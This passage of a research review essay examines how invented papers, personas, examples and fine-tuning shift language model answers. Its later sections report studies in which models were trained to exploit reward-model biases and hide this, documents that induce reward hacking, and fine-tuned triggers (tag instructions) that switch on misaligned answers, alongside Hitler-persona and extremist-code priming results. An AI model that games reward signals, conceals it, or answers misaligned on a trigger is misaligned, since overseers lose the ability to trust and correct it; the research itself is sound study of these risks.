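Newer models also follow the text in their prompt when it conflicts with real research. Windisch (2026), in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 on 250 published cancer trials. The models had to classify whether each trial met its primary endpoint, the main outcome it was designed to test. Some runs used the real abstract, and others used a version with the result reversed and almost everything else unchanged, sometimes with the real article's DOI, a permanent code that identifies a publication.

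| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Real title and abstract | 96–97% |
| Title only | 79–88% |
| DOI only | 63–67% |
| Reversed abstract | 96–99% |
| Reversed abstract with the real DOI | 95–99% |

For the reversed abstracts, accuracy means agreement with the false result. The DOI alone helped the models only slightly, since always answering "positive" would have been right 58% of the time. Adding it to a reversed abstract barely changed their answers. Gemini's changed the most. Of the 104 failed trials that the false abstracts presented as successes, it labeled 96% as successes without the DOI and 92% with it, a difference of about four trials.

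The audit does not show that the models believed the false abstracts. The instructions asked them to classify each trial from the information provided, so a model that suspected a forgery should still have given the answer in the text, and would have scored the same as a model that believed the abstract. The audit does show that current models can follow a supplied document closely even when it contradicts the published record. To test belief, the researchers could have asked the models whether a patient should take the drug.

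Windisch also cites earlier work in which models relied more on stored knowledge the more familiar they were with the subject. If that holds here, we should expect a prompt to have the most influence when the habits are invented. The same papers might have a much smaller effect if they were about "regular exercise" instead of "unicorn voices", especially if they reported that exercise makes people miserable.

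### Which sources carry weight

If models judge the papers as evidence, it should matter who appears to have written them. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagree about one detail of a fictional person, building or event, such as somebody's nationality. The models included Gemma 3 27B, another of the four from the unicorn experiment. Both versions were equally plausible, and the models had to choose between them. The researchers recorded the probability of each answer, first without sources and then with a made-up source attached to each table. Their measure is the change this causes:

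preference = P(A, with sources) − P(A, without sources)

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.50 without sources, and 0.62 when A comes from a civil registry and answer B from a social media user. Its preference for the registry is the difference, 0.12. Subtracting the probability without sources removes any bias the model has toward either answer regardless of its source.

All 13 models favored information with a source over information without one. Overall, they ranked government agencies highest, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users, and 11 of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. They also favored newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers. An academic title made only a slight difference. Repetition had a large effect, and repeating a less credible source's version could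 reverse a model's preference.

Each scenario had several fake papers reporting the same findings, so their effect may come partly from repetition, regardless of how the models judged their quality. But the unicorn papers had no competing source, so the models never had to choose which source to trust.

Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which source was more credible. They compared the answers with the models' behavior for 15 pairs of source types in each of the 13 models, or 195 comparisons in all. In 139 of them, the stated preference went in the same direction as the behavior and was stronger. In 38, about one in five, it went in the opposite direction. Gemma 3 27B, for example, relied more on younger people than on older ones when the two conflicted, but rated older people as more credible. How credible a model says a source is therefore doesn't reliably predict how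 much the model will use what the source reports.

A claim's apparent source seems to matter less when the model learns the claim in training than when it reads it in a prompt. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their training documents to cite well-known people and institutions, believable fictional ones, or none at all, and found no clear difference in how well the models adopted the claims. When they replaced technical terms with everyday language, the models adopted the claims somewhat less on certain tests. In prompts, claims had more effect when the researchers presented them more authoritatively.

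None of these experiments isolates the effect of the features that make the fake papers look like science, such as the journal format and the effect sizes in standard deviations. The placebo arm doesn't either, because it measures the effect of academic style when the content is irrelevant. A direct test would present the finding about unicorn voices as a journal article, as the same article without statistics, and as a forum post. If all three changed the predictions equally, the models would hardly be weighing the papers as evidence.

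### Questions that would separate belief from compliance

Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked the models only for a satisfaction score. They didn't ask what the models thought of the papers, warn them that the papers were invented, or ask for the models' own estimates. Adding these steps would take little work, and a model that believed the papers should respond differently to each step than one that was only going along with them.

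| Addition to the prompt | If the model believes the papers | If the model is complying |
|---|---|---|
| "Are these papers credible?" | It says yes. | It may say no, though its predictions still shift. |
| "Ignore what the person who supplied the papers might want. What is your own best estimate?" | The effect stays. | The effect shrinks or disappears. |
| "These papers are invented." | The effect disappears. | The effect may stay, unless the model takes the warning as a request to ignore them. |

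Asking for the model's own estimate is the most useful of these, because it adds no information about whether the papers are true. A model that believed them would have no reason to change its answer. But "your own estimate" could suggest that the model should disregard the papers, so researchers could compare several wordings, including one that says the papers may or may not be relevant.

The effect of warning the model that the papers are fake is harder to interpret. A model that believed the papers should stop relying on them after the warning, but so might one that was only going along with them, so a vanishing effect fits both explanations. If the effect persists, the model isn't treating the papers as evidence. It may still be going along with the exercise, or the text may simply be shifting the number it gives. The effect could persist, since Windisch cites clinical tests in which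 models often elaborated on fabricated details in the prompt despite attempts to prevent it. Warnings can also fail in training. When Slocum and colleagues began every training document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, only belief in the egregious claims weakened.

Researchers should ask about credibility in a separate request with the same papers, so that the answer doesn't influence the prediction. Orne recommended interviewing people after an experiment, but he warned of a "pact of ignorance", in which the volunteer hides any suspicions and the experimenter is glad not to hear them. Interviewing a model is easier in one respect, because researchers can question it afresh as often as they like. They could also ask it what the papers are for. If the effect were largest in the models that identify the hypothesis, as it was in the volunteers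 who guessed Orne's, that would suggest the models went along with the papers rather than believed them.

Researchers could measure the change by calculating the content effect (half the difference between the original and reversed arms) with and without the added question. Suppose GPT-4o mini's content effect for unicorn voices is 0.38 points normally and 0.19 points when the model gives its own estimate. With 1,200 predictions per arm, the margin of error for the difference between the two effects is about 0.07 points, so a drop of 0.19 would be easy to detect, at least for the study's four scenarios. Each new question would take 16,800 more prompts per model.

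Asking about all seven statements would be useful, because the answers may differ. When a model gives its own estimate, it might keep its higher prediction for unicorn voices but not for messages from mythical beings. It would then accept what the papers report, but extend the finding only when it thought somebody wanted it to.

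## Does other text in the prompt also change answers it does not mention?

Prompts rarely contain fake research, but they often contain worked examples, earlier messages or documents from a search. Such text can also change answers on topics it does not mention, including some with no obvious connection to it.

### A car and a language

Llama 3 8B completes the sentence "The original language of A Secret was" with "French". If a statement that Honda makes the Honda Civic comes first, the model answers "Japanese" instead. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Stochastic Chameleons*. They paired questions from 39 sets of facts with irrelevant statements from the other sets, which produced 106 million prompts. They used versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Pythia that had not been further trained to follow instructions.

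The irrelevant statement changed 38.3% of Llama's answers and 48.0% of Mistral's. Llama's accuracy fell only from 47.2% to 43.1%, since many of the answers that changed were already wrong.

Cheng and colleagues think that in these errors the question determines an abstract class, such as languages, and the irrelevant statement supplies a feature, such as Japan, which together give "Japanese". To test this, they examined 500 answers that were among a model's top three with the irrelevant statement but not among its top ten without it. Of these, 84.4% belonged to the right class, 81.6% used a recognisable feature of the statement and 71.0% did both. The first figure is weak evidence, because almost any sensible answer to a question about languages names a language. The second is stronger evidence, although people can find a link between most pairs of things if they look for one. A separate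 statistical test supports the second finding, because particular statements went with particular answers far more often than they would by chance.

The models' internal activity also fits this account. Earlier layers represent the general class of answer, and later layers represent a specific one. One pathway uses the question and another uses the irrelevant statement. Disabling parts of the second pathway can change the answer from "Japanese" back to "French".

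Older work describes a looser kind of association. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024), a user asks for a recipe to make in a blue pan, and the model suggests blueberry pancakes. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reviews attempts to measure such associations. In one, GPT-3 gave a word lower surprisal (higher probability) the closer its embedding was to those of the words before it. The correlation between surprisal and closeness was −0.46 or −0.61, depending on the embeddings. But ordinary text tends to stay on one topic, so any good predictor of text would show some correlation like this.

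### Harmless facts about Hitler

Context can also change which character a model answers as. Berczi, Kim and colleagues tested this in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. They gave Llama 3.3 70B short questions and answers that fit Adolf Hitler. One answer says that the speaker was born in Austria near the German border, and others are about favorite music or daily habits. Each answer is harmless by itself.

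The researchers then asked five questions about identity, such as the model's name and year of birth, and five about other matters, including what it would do as ruler of the world, what it thinks about men and women, and which historical figures it would invite to dinner. They asked each question 20 times for each number of facts, each time in a new conversation. GPT-4o mini judged whether the answers to the identity questions matched Hitler and scored the other answers for alignment from 0 to 100.

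With about six facts, Llama answered as Hitler half the time, and with 15 it almost always did. Its average alignment score fell from about 92 to about 53, and to between 20 and 30 with 32 facts. GPT-4.1 answered as Hitler nearly as often, but its score fell only to between 70 and 80.

The test questions are unrelated to the facts, but several are ones that Hitler would answer very differently from a helpful assistant. On a broader set of 38 questions, which also covers daily life and science, Llama's score fell only from about 91 to 74. A simple formula shows why the choice of questions matters so much. Let *p* be the probability that the model answers as the persona, *H* the score of the persona's answer to a question and *A* the score of the assistant's. The expected change in the score is then

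*p* × (*H* − *A*)

This formula doesn't include semantic distance. Both characters give the same answer to a question about the boiling point of water, so the question's score doesn't change even if *p* is 1.

Later results fit the formula. Kim, Berczi and Ududec tested nine personas on thirteen models. The models fully adopted the harmless personas and showed almost no misalignment. With harmful personas, up to 80% of their answers to unrelated questions expressed the persona's characteristic views.

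The facts must point to a character the model knows well. Earlier researchers had fine-tuned models on lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names. In a prompt, these lists produced essentially no change of persona, even with 90 examples. Hitler is also an unusually easy case. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used the same method on Llama 3.3 70B with 15 other personas, including Charles Darwin and a generic Victorian spiritualist. On average, the model took on the identity in 25% of answers with 10 facts and 50% with 32. These averages combine famous people, whom it imitated 80% to 100% of the time, with obscure ones it never imitated.

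Llama is probably playing a role in these conversations. A reader who tried to replicate the LessWrong experiment put all the facts in one message, and Llama responded that the user seemed to be building a profile of someone. Berczi and colleagues replied that they had noticed the same thing and that the effect is "largely role-play". Sturgeon and colleagues also found that facts in the prompt changed Llama's answers much more than they changed its internal representation of what is true.

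### The sigmoid model

As the number of facts grows, the share of answers given as Hitler stays low at first, rises steeply and then levels off. This S-shaped curve is called a *sigmoid*. Berczi and colleagues fitted it with a model from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. That model treats the context as evidence for one of two hypotheses, in this case that the speaker is Hitler or that it is the usual assistant. If *p* is the probability of the Hitler hypothesis after *N* facts,

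log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* + γ*N*^(1 − α)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds. The number *b* is its value before any facts, and is strongly negative because the model normally answers as an assistant. γ sets how strongly the facts count, and α, between 0 and 1, makes each additional fact count for less than the one before. Solving for *p* gives the sigmoid:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*b* + γ*N*^(1 − α))))

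Suppose *b* is −6, γ is 2.45 and α is 0.5. (I chose these values to resemble Llama's curve.) The probability is then 3% after one fact, 15% after three, 50% after six, 85% after ten and 97% after fifteen. Each fact adds less to the log odds than the last, yet the probability jumps in the middle, because the same change in log odds matters most when the two hypotheses are about equally likely. The halfway point is where the right side of the first equation equals zero:

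*N* = (−*b*/γ)^(1/(1 − α))

A persona with a less negative *b* therefore needs fewer facts.

Bigelow and colleagues developed the equation mainly with Llama 3.1 8B, which received up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers from a persona such as a psychopath or a nihilist. They also added vectors of varying strength to the model's internal activity to push it towards or away from the persona. The equation represents these vectors as an added term in the log odds. Its predictions for strengths not used to fit it had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

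That is impressive, but a good fit to one rising curve is weaker evidence, because many processes produce curves that start near 0, rise and level off near 1. "Belief" in this model also just means the tendency to answer in a certain way, which a language model playing a role has too. The horizontal axis is the number of facts, so the sigmoid can't be compared directly with the curve in the fake-papers experiment, which keeps the number of papers fixed and varies the questions.

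### Confining the persona with tags

Berczi and colleagues also used tags to control when the persona appeared. They mixed Hitler facts with an equal number of ordinary assistant answers, such as a statement that an AI has no birthplace, and put start and end tags around only the Hitler facts. When a later question had the tags, Llama answered as Hitler almost every time. Without them, it stayed closer to the usual assistant. When they tagged the assistant answers instead, the pattern reversed, and untagged questions brought out the Hitler persona.

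The tagged and untagged versions of a question mean the same thing, so no measure of semantic distance could predict which one gets Hitler's answer. The model had learned to give Hitler's answers or its usual ones depending on the formatting.

Models can even pick up a persona from text with no meaningful connection to the test questions. Radmard (2025), in *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*, prompted models to be either safe or unsafe advisers and then asked them nonsense questions, such as whether teaspoons would whistle symphonies when magnets learn origami. The two kinds of adviser leaned towards "yes" or "no" on different questions. Radmard then put the questions that best distinguished them into a fresh prompt, along with one adviser's answers. In most cases, prewritten unsafe advice was more likely after the unsafe adviser's answers than after random answers to the same questions.

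This shows that such transfer is possible, but not that it is common. Radmard chose the questions with the largest difference between the advisers and measured the probability of prepared answers rather than what the models would write. Removing the original persona prompt while collecting the yes-or-no answers reversed the effect in Mistral Small 24B, and the results for Llama 3.1 8B were mixed.

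### Five numbers and a dinner party

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. They did not see this effect when they put up to 256 of the code examples in GPT-4o's prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. *Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming* (Abram, 2026) revisits this result with numbers instead of code.

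Abram's prompt contains five examples in which somebody asks for a number and gets one, followed by a request to choose 20 historical or fictional guests for a dinner party. Abram used ten versions, including arbitrary numbers, lucky numbers, emergency numbers, codes used by white supremacists, nonsense words and a baseline without examples. Abram ran each version 100 times on each of three Claude models and counted the villains, dictators and similar figures among the guests.

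| Model | Effect of the examples on the guest list |
|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | no increase in dark figures |
| Sonnet 4.6 | more dark figures with every set of examples; a few lists consisted entirely of Nazi leaders after extremist codes |
| Opus 4.6 | more dark figures, but with increases two to four times smaller than Sonnet's |

Nonsense words affected Sonnet differently. About 40% of its replies were more nonsense instead of a guest list, so it was copying the form of the examples.

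Abram concludes that the effect requires a capable enough model, because a smaller one lacks the rich cultural associations that connect 1488 with Nazism. A minimum capability is plausible, but three models are little evidence for it. Haiku 4.5 is also from an earlier generation than the other two, and Opus, the most capable, reacted less than Sonnet.

The experiment doesn't overturn the negative result for GPT-4o either. Abram changed the examples, the models and the test, and didn't give GPT-4o the numbers.

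Abram measures the effect of each set of numbers against a baseline without examples. But arbitrary numbers such as 284 and 517 also made Sonnet's lists darker, so some of the effect of the extremist codes presumably comes from having any irrelevant examples in the prompt. Comparing the extremist codes with the arbitrary numbers would separate this effect from that of the codes themselves, much as the placebo papers do in the unicorn experiment. The lists of Nazi leaders are harder to explain by the format of the examples alone, because Abram reports them only for the extremist codes.

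### Examples to follow and documents to consult

Research papers come as information to consult, whereas the Hitler facts and the numbers come as answers already given. This difference can decide whether the text changes other answers. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the same eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, either as an assistant's earlier answers or as excerpts from documents. They repeated this with ten different sets of advice on each subject and asked 64 questions, most of them about other things.

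Gemini gave misaligned answers more often after the example answers than after the documents, by 30.0 percentage points for finance and 31.6 for sports. After the documents, the rate was below 1%. For instance, when asked about feeling isolated after a move abroad, Gemini recommended cutting off the person's social support if it had seen the examples, but suggested learning the language gradually and building a community if it had seen the documents.

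Liu and colleagues then told Gemini to continue in the style of the text in its prompt, and the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 68.0% in one test with the financial documents. In a separate test on questions unrelated to the advice, the instruction had no such effect when the documents contained safe advice. So the broad change required both harmful content and a reason to imitate it.

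These results make it unlikely that an inferred persona explains the slopes in the fake-papers experiment, where the model is not asked to imitate the papers. But the results come from different models, and they involve advice that Gemini has good reason to reject, whereas no model has evidence against the benefits of unicorn voices.

These results also complicate Abram's claim about capability. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller gap than Gemini (10.9 points for finance), and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 showed none. Being capable enough may be necessary for this kind of spread, but it isn't sufficient.

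### Reading and conversation

Documents can still change a model's opinions when it isn't told to imitate them. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, had six models read conservative or progressive works of up to 80,000 words, such as *The Conservative Mind* and *Development as Freedom*. Before and after reading, the models took sides on 51 political questions on topics like gun control and single-use plastics. They also completed tasks in which the choice of a software tool implied a political position. In another condition, the models searched for material on the same subjects themselves.

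| Model | Stated positions changed by reading | Actions changed by reading | Stated positions changed by own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4% | 17.8% | 10.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 25.6% | 9.5% |
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 23.3% | 10.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 6.7% | 15.6% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.2% | 9.1% | 10.1% |

Some of these changes may be random, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. But stated positions moved towards the politics of the text, which random variation wouldn't explain. Actions and stated positions didn't always change together. Gemini changed its actions about twice as often as its stated positions.

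Conversation had larger effects. After ten rounds of debate with another model, GPT-5 changed its stated position on 54.7% of questions about moral dilemmas and safety. When the other model tried to persuade it with facts, the figure was 72.7%. Stated positions mostly changed in the first few rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on. However, the conversations were about the same questions the researchers asked afterwards, so the results show persuasion on those questions rather than spread to others.

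The reading experiment can show spread, because a book of conservative philosophy may influence an answer about plastics without discussing them. To test this, Geng and colleagues found the sentences closest in meaning to each question with text-embedding-3-large, the embedding model also used to order the unicorn statements. They then either removed those sentences from the text or gave the language model only those sentences.

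After reading conservative texts with the 200 sentences closest to the topic removed, Grok 4 still changed its position in 90% of cases. The researchers conclude that the overall framing matters more than specific information about a topic. But the ten closest sentences alone changed its position in 76.7% of cases, which suggests that a few relevant sentences are nearly enough, though not necessary. Both results could occur because almost any part of a one-sided text reveals its politics, and the model infers the remaining positions from that. The test covered only three conservative texts and ten topics, so one answer changes the result by 3.3 percentage points.

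### How the effect should change with distance

These experiments suggest at least three ways text can affect an answer it doesn't mention. Each predicts a different curve for the size of the effect as the questions get further in meaning from the text.

| How the effect spreads | When an answer changes | Curve over semantic distance |
|---|---|---|
| Similar topic | the question resembles a claim in the text | falls with distance, gradually or in steps |
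| Inferred persona | the persona would answer differently from the assistant | no regular slope, and can be high even for distant questions |
| Abstract class | the question asks for a kind of thing that the text can supply | depends on the kind of answer, with sudden jumps |

The Honda example shows why the last curve could be so irregular. A question about the number of wheels on a Honda Civic is very close to the text, but "Japan" doesn't help to answer it. A question about the language of a film is much further from the text, yet "Japan" can easily influence the answer.

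The unicorn results fit similarity of topic best. A cheerful or gullible persona might raise every prediction, but it wouldn't by itself raise predictions near one end of a row, lower them near the other and swap the two when the findings reverse. An abstract class isn't enough by itself either, because the papers contain both a good effect and a bad one. Something must still determine which one the model applies to each new habit, and resemblance is the obvious candidate.

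None of the experiments on facts, numbers, reading or irrelevant statements arranged its test questions by distance, so none produced a curve to compare with the unicorn curve. Geng and colleagues measured the distance between sentences and questions, but only to decide which sentences to remove or keep. The correlations for GPT-3 use a graded measure, but for single words in ordinary text.

Liu and colleagues come closest to testing whether the effect weakens on more distant questions, because they separated 35 questions unrelated to money, physical risk and similar subjects from the other 29. On the unrelated questions, the gap between examples and documents was 27.5 points for finance and 30.0 for sports. Combined with the gaps for all 64 questions, these figures imply a gap of about 33 points on the other 29 for both subjects. The effect shrank only slightly on the more distant questions,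 as we would expect if Gemini had picked up a reckless character rather than a view about money or sports. But two groups of questions are too few to show where a decline begins or whether it is smooth.

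## Is the spread different when the claims are trained into the weights?

In all of these experiments, the influential text was in the prompt. Somebody could instead train a model on the unicorn papers and then, with no papers in the prompt, ask it about messages from mythical beings. The findings might spread differently in that case.

When the papers are in the context, the model processes them together with the question, so it can use them for one question and ignore them for another. Training happens before anyone asks the question. It changes the weights to make the training text more likely, and the changed weights then produce every answer, including answers about tax law. Dherin and colleagues showed algebraically that a context acts like a weight change that differs from question to question. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) points out that fine-tuning makes one fixed change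 instead. Full fine-tuning also stores the new material in the same weights that hold everything the model learned before.

We can calculate roughly what a fixed change does to other answers. The *gradient* of a text is a list with one number per weight, showing how fast the text's log-probability rises as that weight increases. A simple training step on a text with gradient *g* adds η*g* to the weights, where η is a small number called the learning rate. The log-probability of an answer with gradient *h* then changes by about

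η(*g* · *h*)

Suppose a model has only two weights, the learning rate η is 0.01 and the unicorn papers have the gradient (3, 1). An answer with the gradient (2, 0) gains 0.01 × (3 × 2 + 1 × 0) = 0.06 in log-probability, which makes it about 6% more likely. The probability of an answer with the gradient (−1, 3) doesn't change, because 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. Texts with related meanings probably often depend on the same weights, so we should expect some spread by meaning. But the formula includes only the gradients, not meaning, so training can also change answers on unrelated subjects.

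### Rules and resemblance

An early comparison, *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022), suggested that models generalise from context by resemblance and from their weights by rules. In its test, a learner is told that red squares and red circles are "zup" and blue circles are "mip", and has to name a blue square. A learner who looks for a simple rule will answer "mip", because color alone explains all three examples. A learner who goes by overall resemblance has reason to give either answer, because a blue square shares its shape with a "zup" example and its color with the "mip" example.

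The researchers trained small transformers from scratch, using lists of numbers in place of colors and shapes. Transformers that learned the labels in training always followed the rule. Those that got the labels only in their context chose each label about equally often.

Learning from context doesn't always favor resemblance, so it may not explain the unicorn gradient by itself. When Chan and colleagues tested language models in context with words for colors and shapes, a model with 70 billion parameters partly followed the rule, while one with a billion parameters hardly did. They also got a small transformer to follow rules in context by training it on examples that required them. A model's preference for resemblance in context therefore depends on its size and training. The researchers didn't test how the language models generalized from their weights, because they would have had to control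 the training data.

### Conclusions that follow from the text

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared putting invented facts in the context of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash with fine-tuning the model on them. They tested whether the model could draw conclusions that follow from those facts.

| Invented facts | Conclusion tested | Result |
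|---|---|---|
| 3,600 short descriptions of fictional celebrities | the name, given the description, after learning them in the opposite order | context nearly perfect, fine-tuning near zero |
| 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" | the reverse comparison | context better, by a smaller margin |
| 69 pairs of statements such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." | what follows from both | context much better |
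| 2,200 short articles about 110 categories with nonsense names | reversals and combinations of facts | context better |
| the same articles | everything implied by the only known fact about a category, its parent category | hard for both, little difference |

The fine-tuned model scored worse on the celebrities than guessing, which would have got about a quarter right. It always chose names it had learned to produce after a description, even though they belonged to other people.

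There were exceptions. Fine-tuned models got some reversals right in the articles, perhaps because other facts in the articles supported the same conclusions. On some tests, a smaller version of Gemini did worse with the information in context than after fine-tuning. Context also helped less when the researchers gave the celebrities nonsense names.

Lampinen and colleagues then had a model write out conclusions from facts in its context, and added those conclusions to the training text. Fine-tuning on the expanded text often worked better than putting the facts in context. The model could evidently learn the conclusions through fine-tuning, but training on the original facts alone wasn't enough for it to reach them.

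All these conclusions are correct, so spreading further is an improvement. The unicorn papers don't imply anything about other mythical beings, and a method that draws valid conclusions well won't necessarily spread a finding further to cases that are only similar.

### One strange text

Training can also spread a claim to unrelated questions. *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) introduces Outlandish, a collection of 1,320 short texts ranging from plain facts to scrambled words. Each text contains one of 12 keywords, which are colors, places, jobs or foods. One text describes hurricanes as popular gathering places and ends by claiming that people most often associate joy with the color vermilion.

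The researchers trained a model on one text at a time. For 20 to 40 consecutive batches, they replaced one of the eight ordinary training examples with the text. After training on the hurricane text, the model sometimes gave vermilion as the color of sand, polluted water or human skin.

To measure this *priming*, they compared the keyword's probability before and after training in test sentences on the same theme, such as "The color of sand is":

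priming = average of (P after / P before)

Suppose the probability of "vermilion" rises from 0.01% to 0.5% in one sentence and from 1% to 2% in another. The ratios are 50 and 2, which average to a score of 26, although the word is still unlikely in both sentences. A high score therefore doesn't always mean the model's usual answer has changed. In some cases, though, the keyword did replace an answer the model had been confident in.

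The best predictor of priming was the probability the model gave the keyword in its text before training. The keyword usually spread to other sentences if that probability was below about one in a thousand, and mostly didn't if it was higher. This held for versions of PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama. The pattern appeared after only three presentations of a text, 20 batches apart.

Sun and colleagues tested whether surprise causes the spread by rewriting the 48 texts that had spread most. The new versions led up to the keyword gradually, for instance mentioning a bright red-orange before "vermilion". The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by about 50% in Gemma and Llama, and PaLM 2 still learned the original texts. This is good evidence that surprise matters, although the rewriting also made the texts longer and changed their wording.

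It is unclear why surprise has this effect. The first training step raises the keyword's internal score in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the keyword's current probability. This factor is 0.99 when *p* is 1% and 0.9999 when *p* is 0.01%, so the first step is almost equally strong in both cases. But the model needs a larger total change to learn a less likely keyword. In PaLM 2, priming rose together with how well the model had learned the text, but in Gemma and Llama it didn't.

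A model can also learn a text with much less priming. When the researchers cancelled the largest 8% of the weight changes, PaLM 2's median priming score fell by 96%, while its memory of the texts stayed largely intact.

The closest thing to a test of whether distance matters was a comparison between themes. A text about a color affected sentences about colors much more than sentences about jobs or countries, which it still affected slightly. But within a theme, the spread doesn't follow resemblance in any obvious way. Joy is nothing like polluted water, and the sentences about them are alike only in calling for the same kind of answer. Similarly, a statement about Honda could change a model's answer about the language of a film.

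The researchers also put each text in the prompt instead of training the model on it. They told the model that the story was true and that "numerous strange consequences can be drawn", then gave it the test sentences. The relationship between surprise and priming was much weaker than after training, though somewhat visible for a few keywords such as "electrician". This shows that surprise predicts spread less well in context, but it doesn't necessarily mean that less spread occurs.

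The unicorn papers contain very surprising claims, so these results suggest that training on them would affect other answers too. It's harder to predict which ones, because priming measures the probability of one repeated word, while a satisfaction score can change without the model repeating anything from the papers.

### People in Paris who code in Java

Sound inferences and false associations may come from the same process. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination*, fine-tuned five open models on facts about people with made-up names. The models learned where each person lives, but they learned which language the person speaks in only a fifth of cases. If Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, a model that learns only that Raul lives in Paris can infer that he speaks French too. The researchers then replaced the languages with things unrelated to where people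 live, so that people in Paris code in Java, for example.

They measured where the expected answer came among all the candidates when the model ranked them by probability, counting from 0.

| Model | City and real language | City and wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and color | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
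| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

Each set had five facts and five matching answers, so random guessing would average 4.5. A model that had learned to name a color, but not which one, would average 2.0. All five models were nearly perfect with real languages. They scored below 2.0 in 17 of the 20 other cases, though Gemma and OLMo did so only narrowly for professions and colors. Qwen did no better than chance when the cities had the wrong languages.

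Huang and colleagues seem too harsh in calling the unconnected inferences hallucinations. In the training data, everybody in Paris whose programming language is known codes in Java, so it is reasonable to bet that Raul does too, just as it may be reasonable to expect some benefit from messages from mythical beings. The model would be wrong to be certain, but a ranking doesn't show how certain it was.

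The researchers explain the effect with a very simple transformer. They prove that training it favors solutions with a small *nuclear norm*, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values and tends to be small when the rows follow a few shared patterns. A tiny table shows how this can fill a gap:

| | Lives in Paris | Speaks French |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | *x* |

The nuclear norm of this table is √((*x* − 1)² + 4) if *x* is between 0 and 1, and 1 + *x* if *x* is larger. It is smallest at *x* = 1, where Raul's row matches Alice's. By contrast, the sum of the squared entries, 3 + *x*², is smallest at *x* = 0, which leaves the gap empty. Changing the second heading to "Codes in Java" does not change the calculation. This example simplifies the proof, which concerns a matrix of weights, but it shows how learning can extend a pattern whether or not there is a reason for it.

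### Invented research about reward models

Other experiments have used fabricated research as training data. In preliminary work, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's tendency to *reward hack*, or get high scores in unintended ways (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). The documents contained no demonstrations of reward hacking, but training on them could still make a model reward hack more or less often.

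A *reward model* is a program that scores a language model's answers during training. Earlier in 2025, Anthropic had trained a model to exploit invented flaws in reward models and to hide this. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated this with Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They first trained it on generated documents that describe 52 supposed biases of reward models and mention a study from Oxford. The supposed biases include favoring recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is completely unsuitable, and favoring an unusual style of variable names in Python code.

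The researchers then trained the model to exploit 46 of these biases by showing it pairs of answers and raising the probability of the one that exploited more of them. They left five other biases out of this second stage, but the model still exploited those five more often afterwards. When they instead fine-tuned it only on the better answer from each pair, it exploited the five less often than it had after reading the documents. They suspect that some of those answers could have exploited one of the five but didn't, which would have taught the model not to.

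The model behind the first result had already read about all 52 biases, so the result is less like the unicorn experiment than it may look. The equivalent would be fake papers that covered all seven habits in a row, followed by training the model to use the findings about five of them. The biases also don't resemble each other much. Chocolate in a salad dressing and variable names in Python are related only because reward models supposedly score both highly. A model that has learned to raise those scores could therefore use both, however far apart they are in meaning.

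Sheshadri and colleagues also tested biases that appeared only in the prompt. The model read several news articles, one of which said, for example, that reward models give higher scores to answers with bullet points. It then answered a question about a different article. The model followed the preference only slightly more often than when the article attributed it to somebody else, such as a mathematician. So training on many biases made the model only slightly more likely to act on a new one described in its prompt.

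### Reworded triggers

The closest thing to a semantic gradient after training comes from work on *triggers*, phrases that switch a trained behavior on. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned models on harmful medical advice. Every question in the training data ended with the same instruction, to put the answer between a start tag and an end tag. Saxena tested the models on eight unrelated questions, such as what the model would do as a world leader, with the original instruction, a reworded one or none. In a second version of the experiment, the instruction was to begin the answer with "it looks like a duck".

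| Instruction given to Qwen 2.5 14B | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Respond only within the tags (as in training) | 21.8% |
| Wrap the entire response between the tags | 11.2% |
| Use the tags | 10.0% |
| No instruction about tags | below 0.2% |
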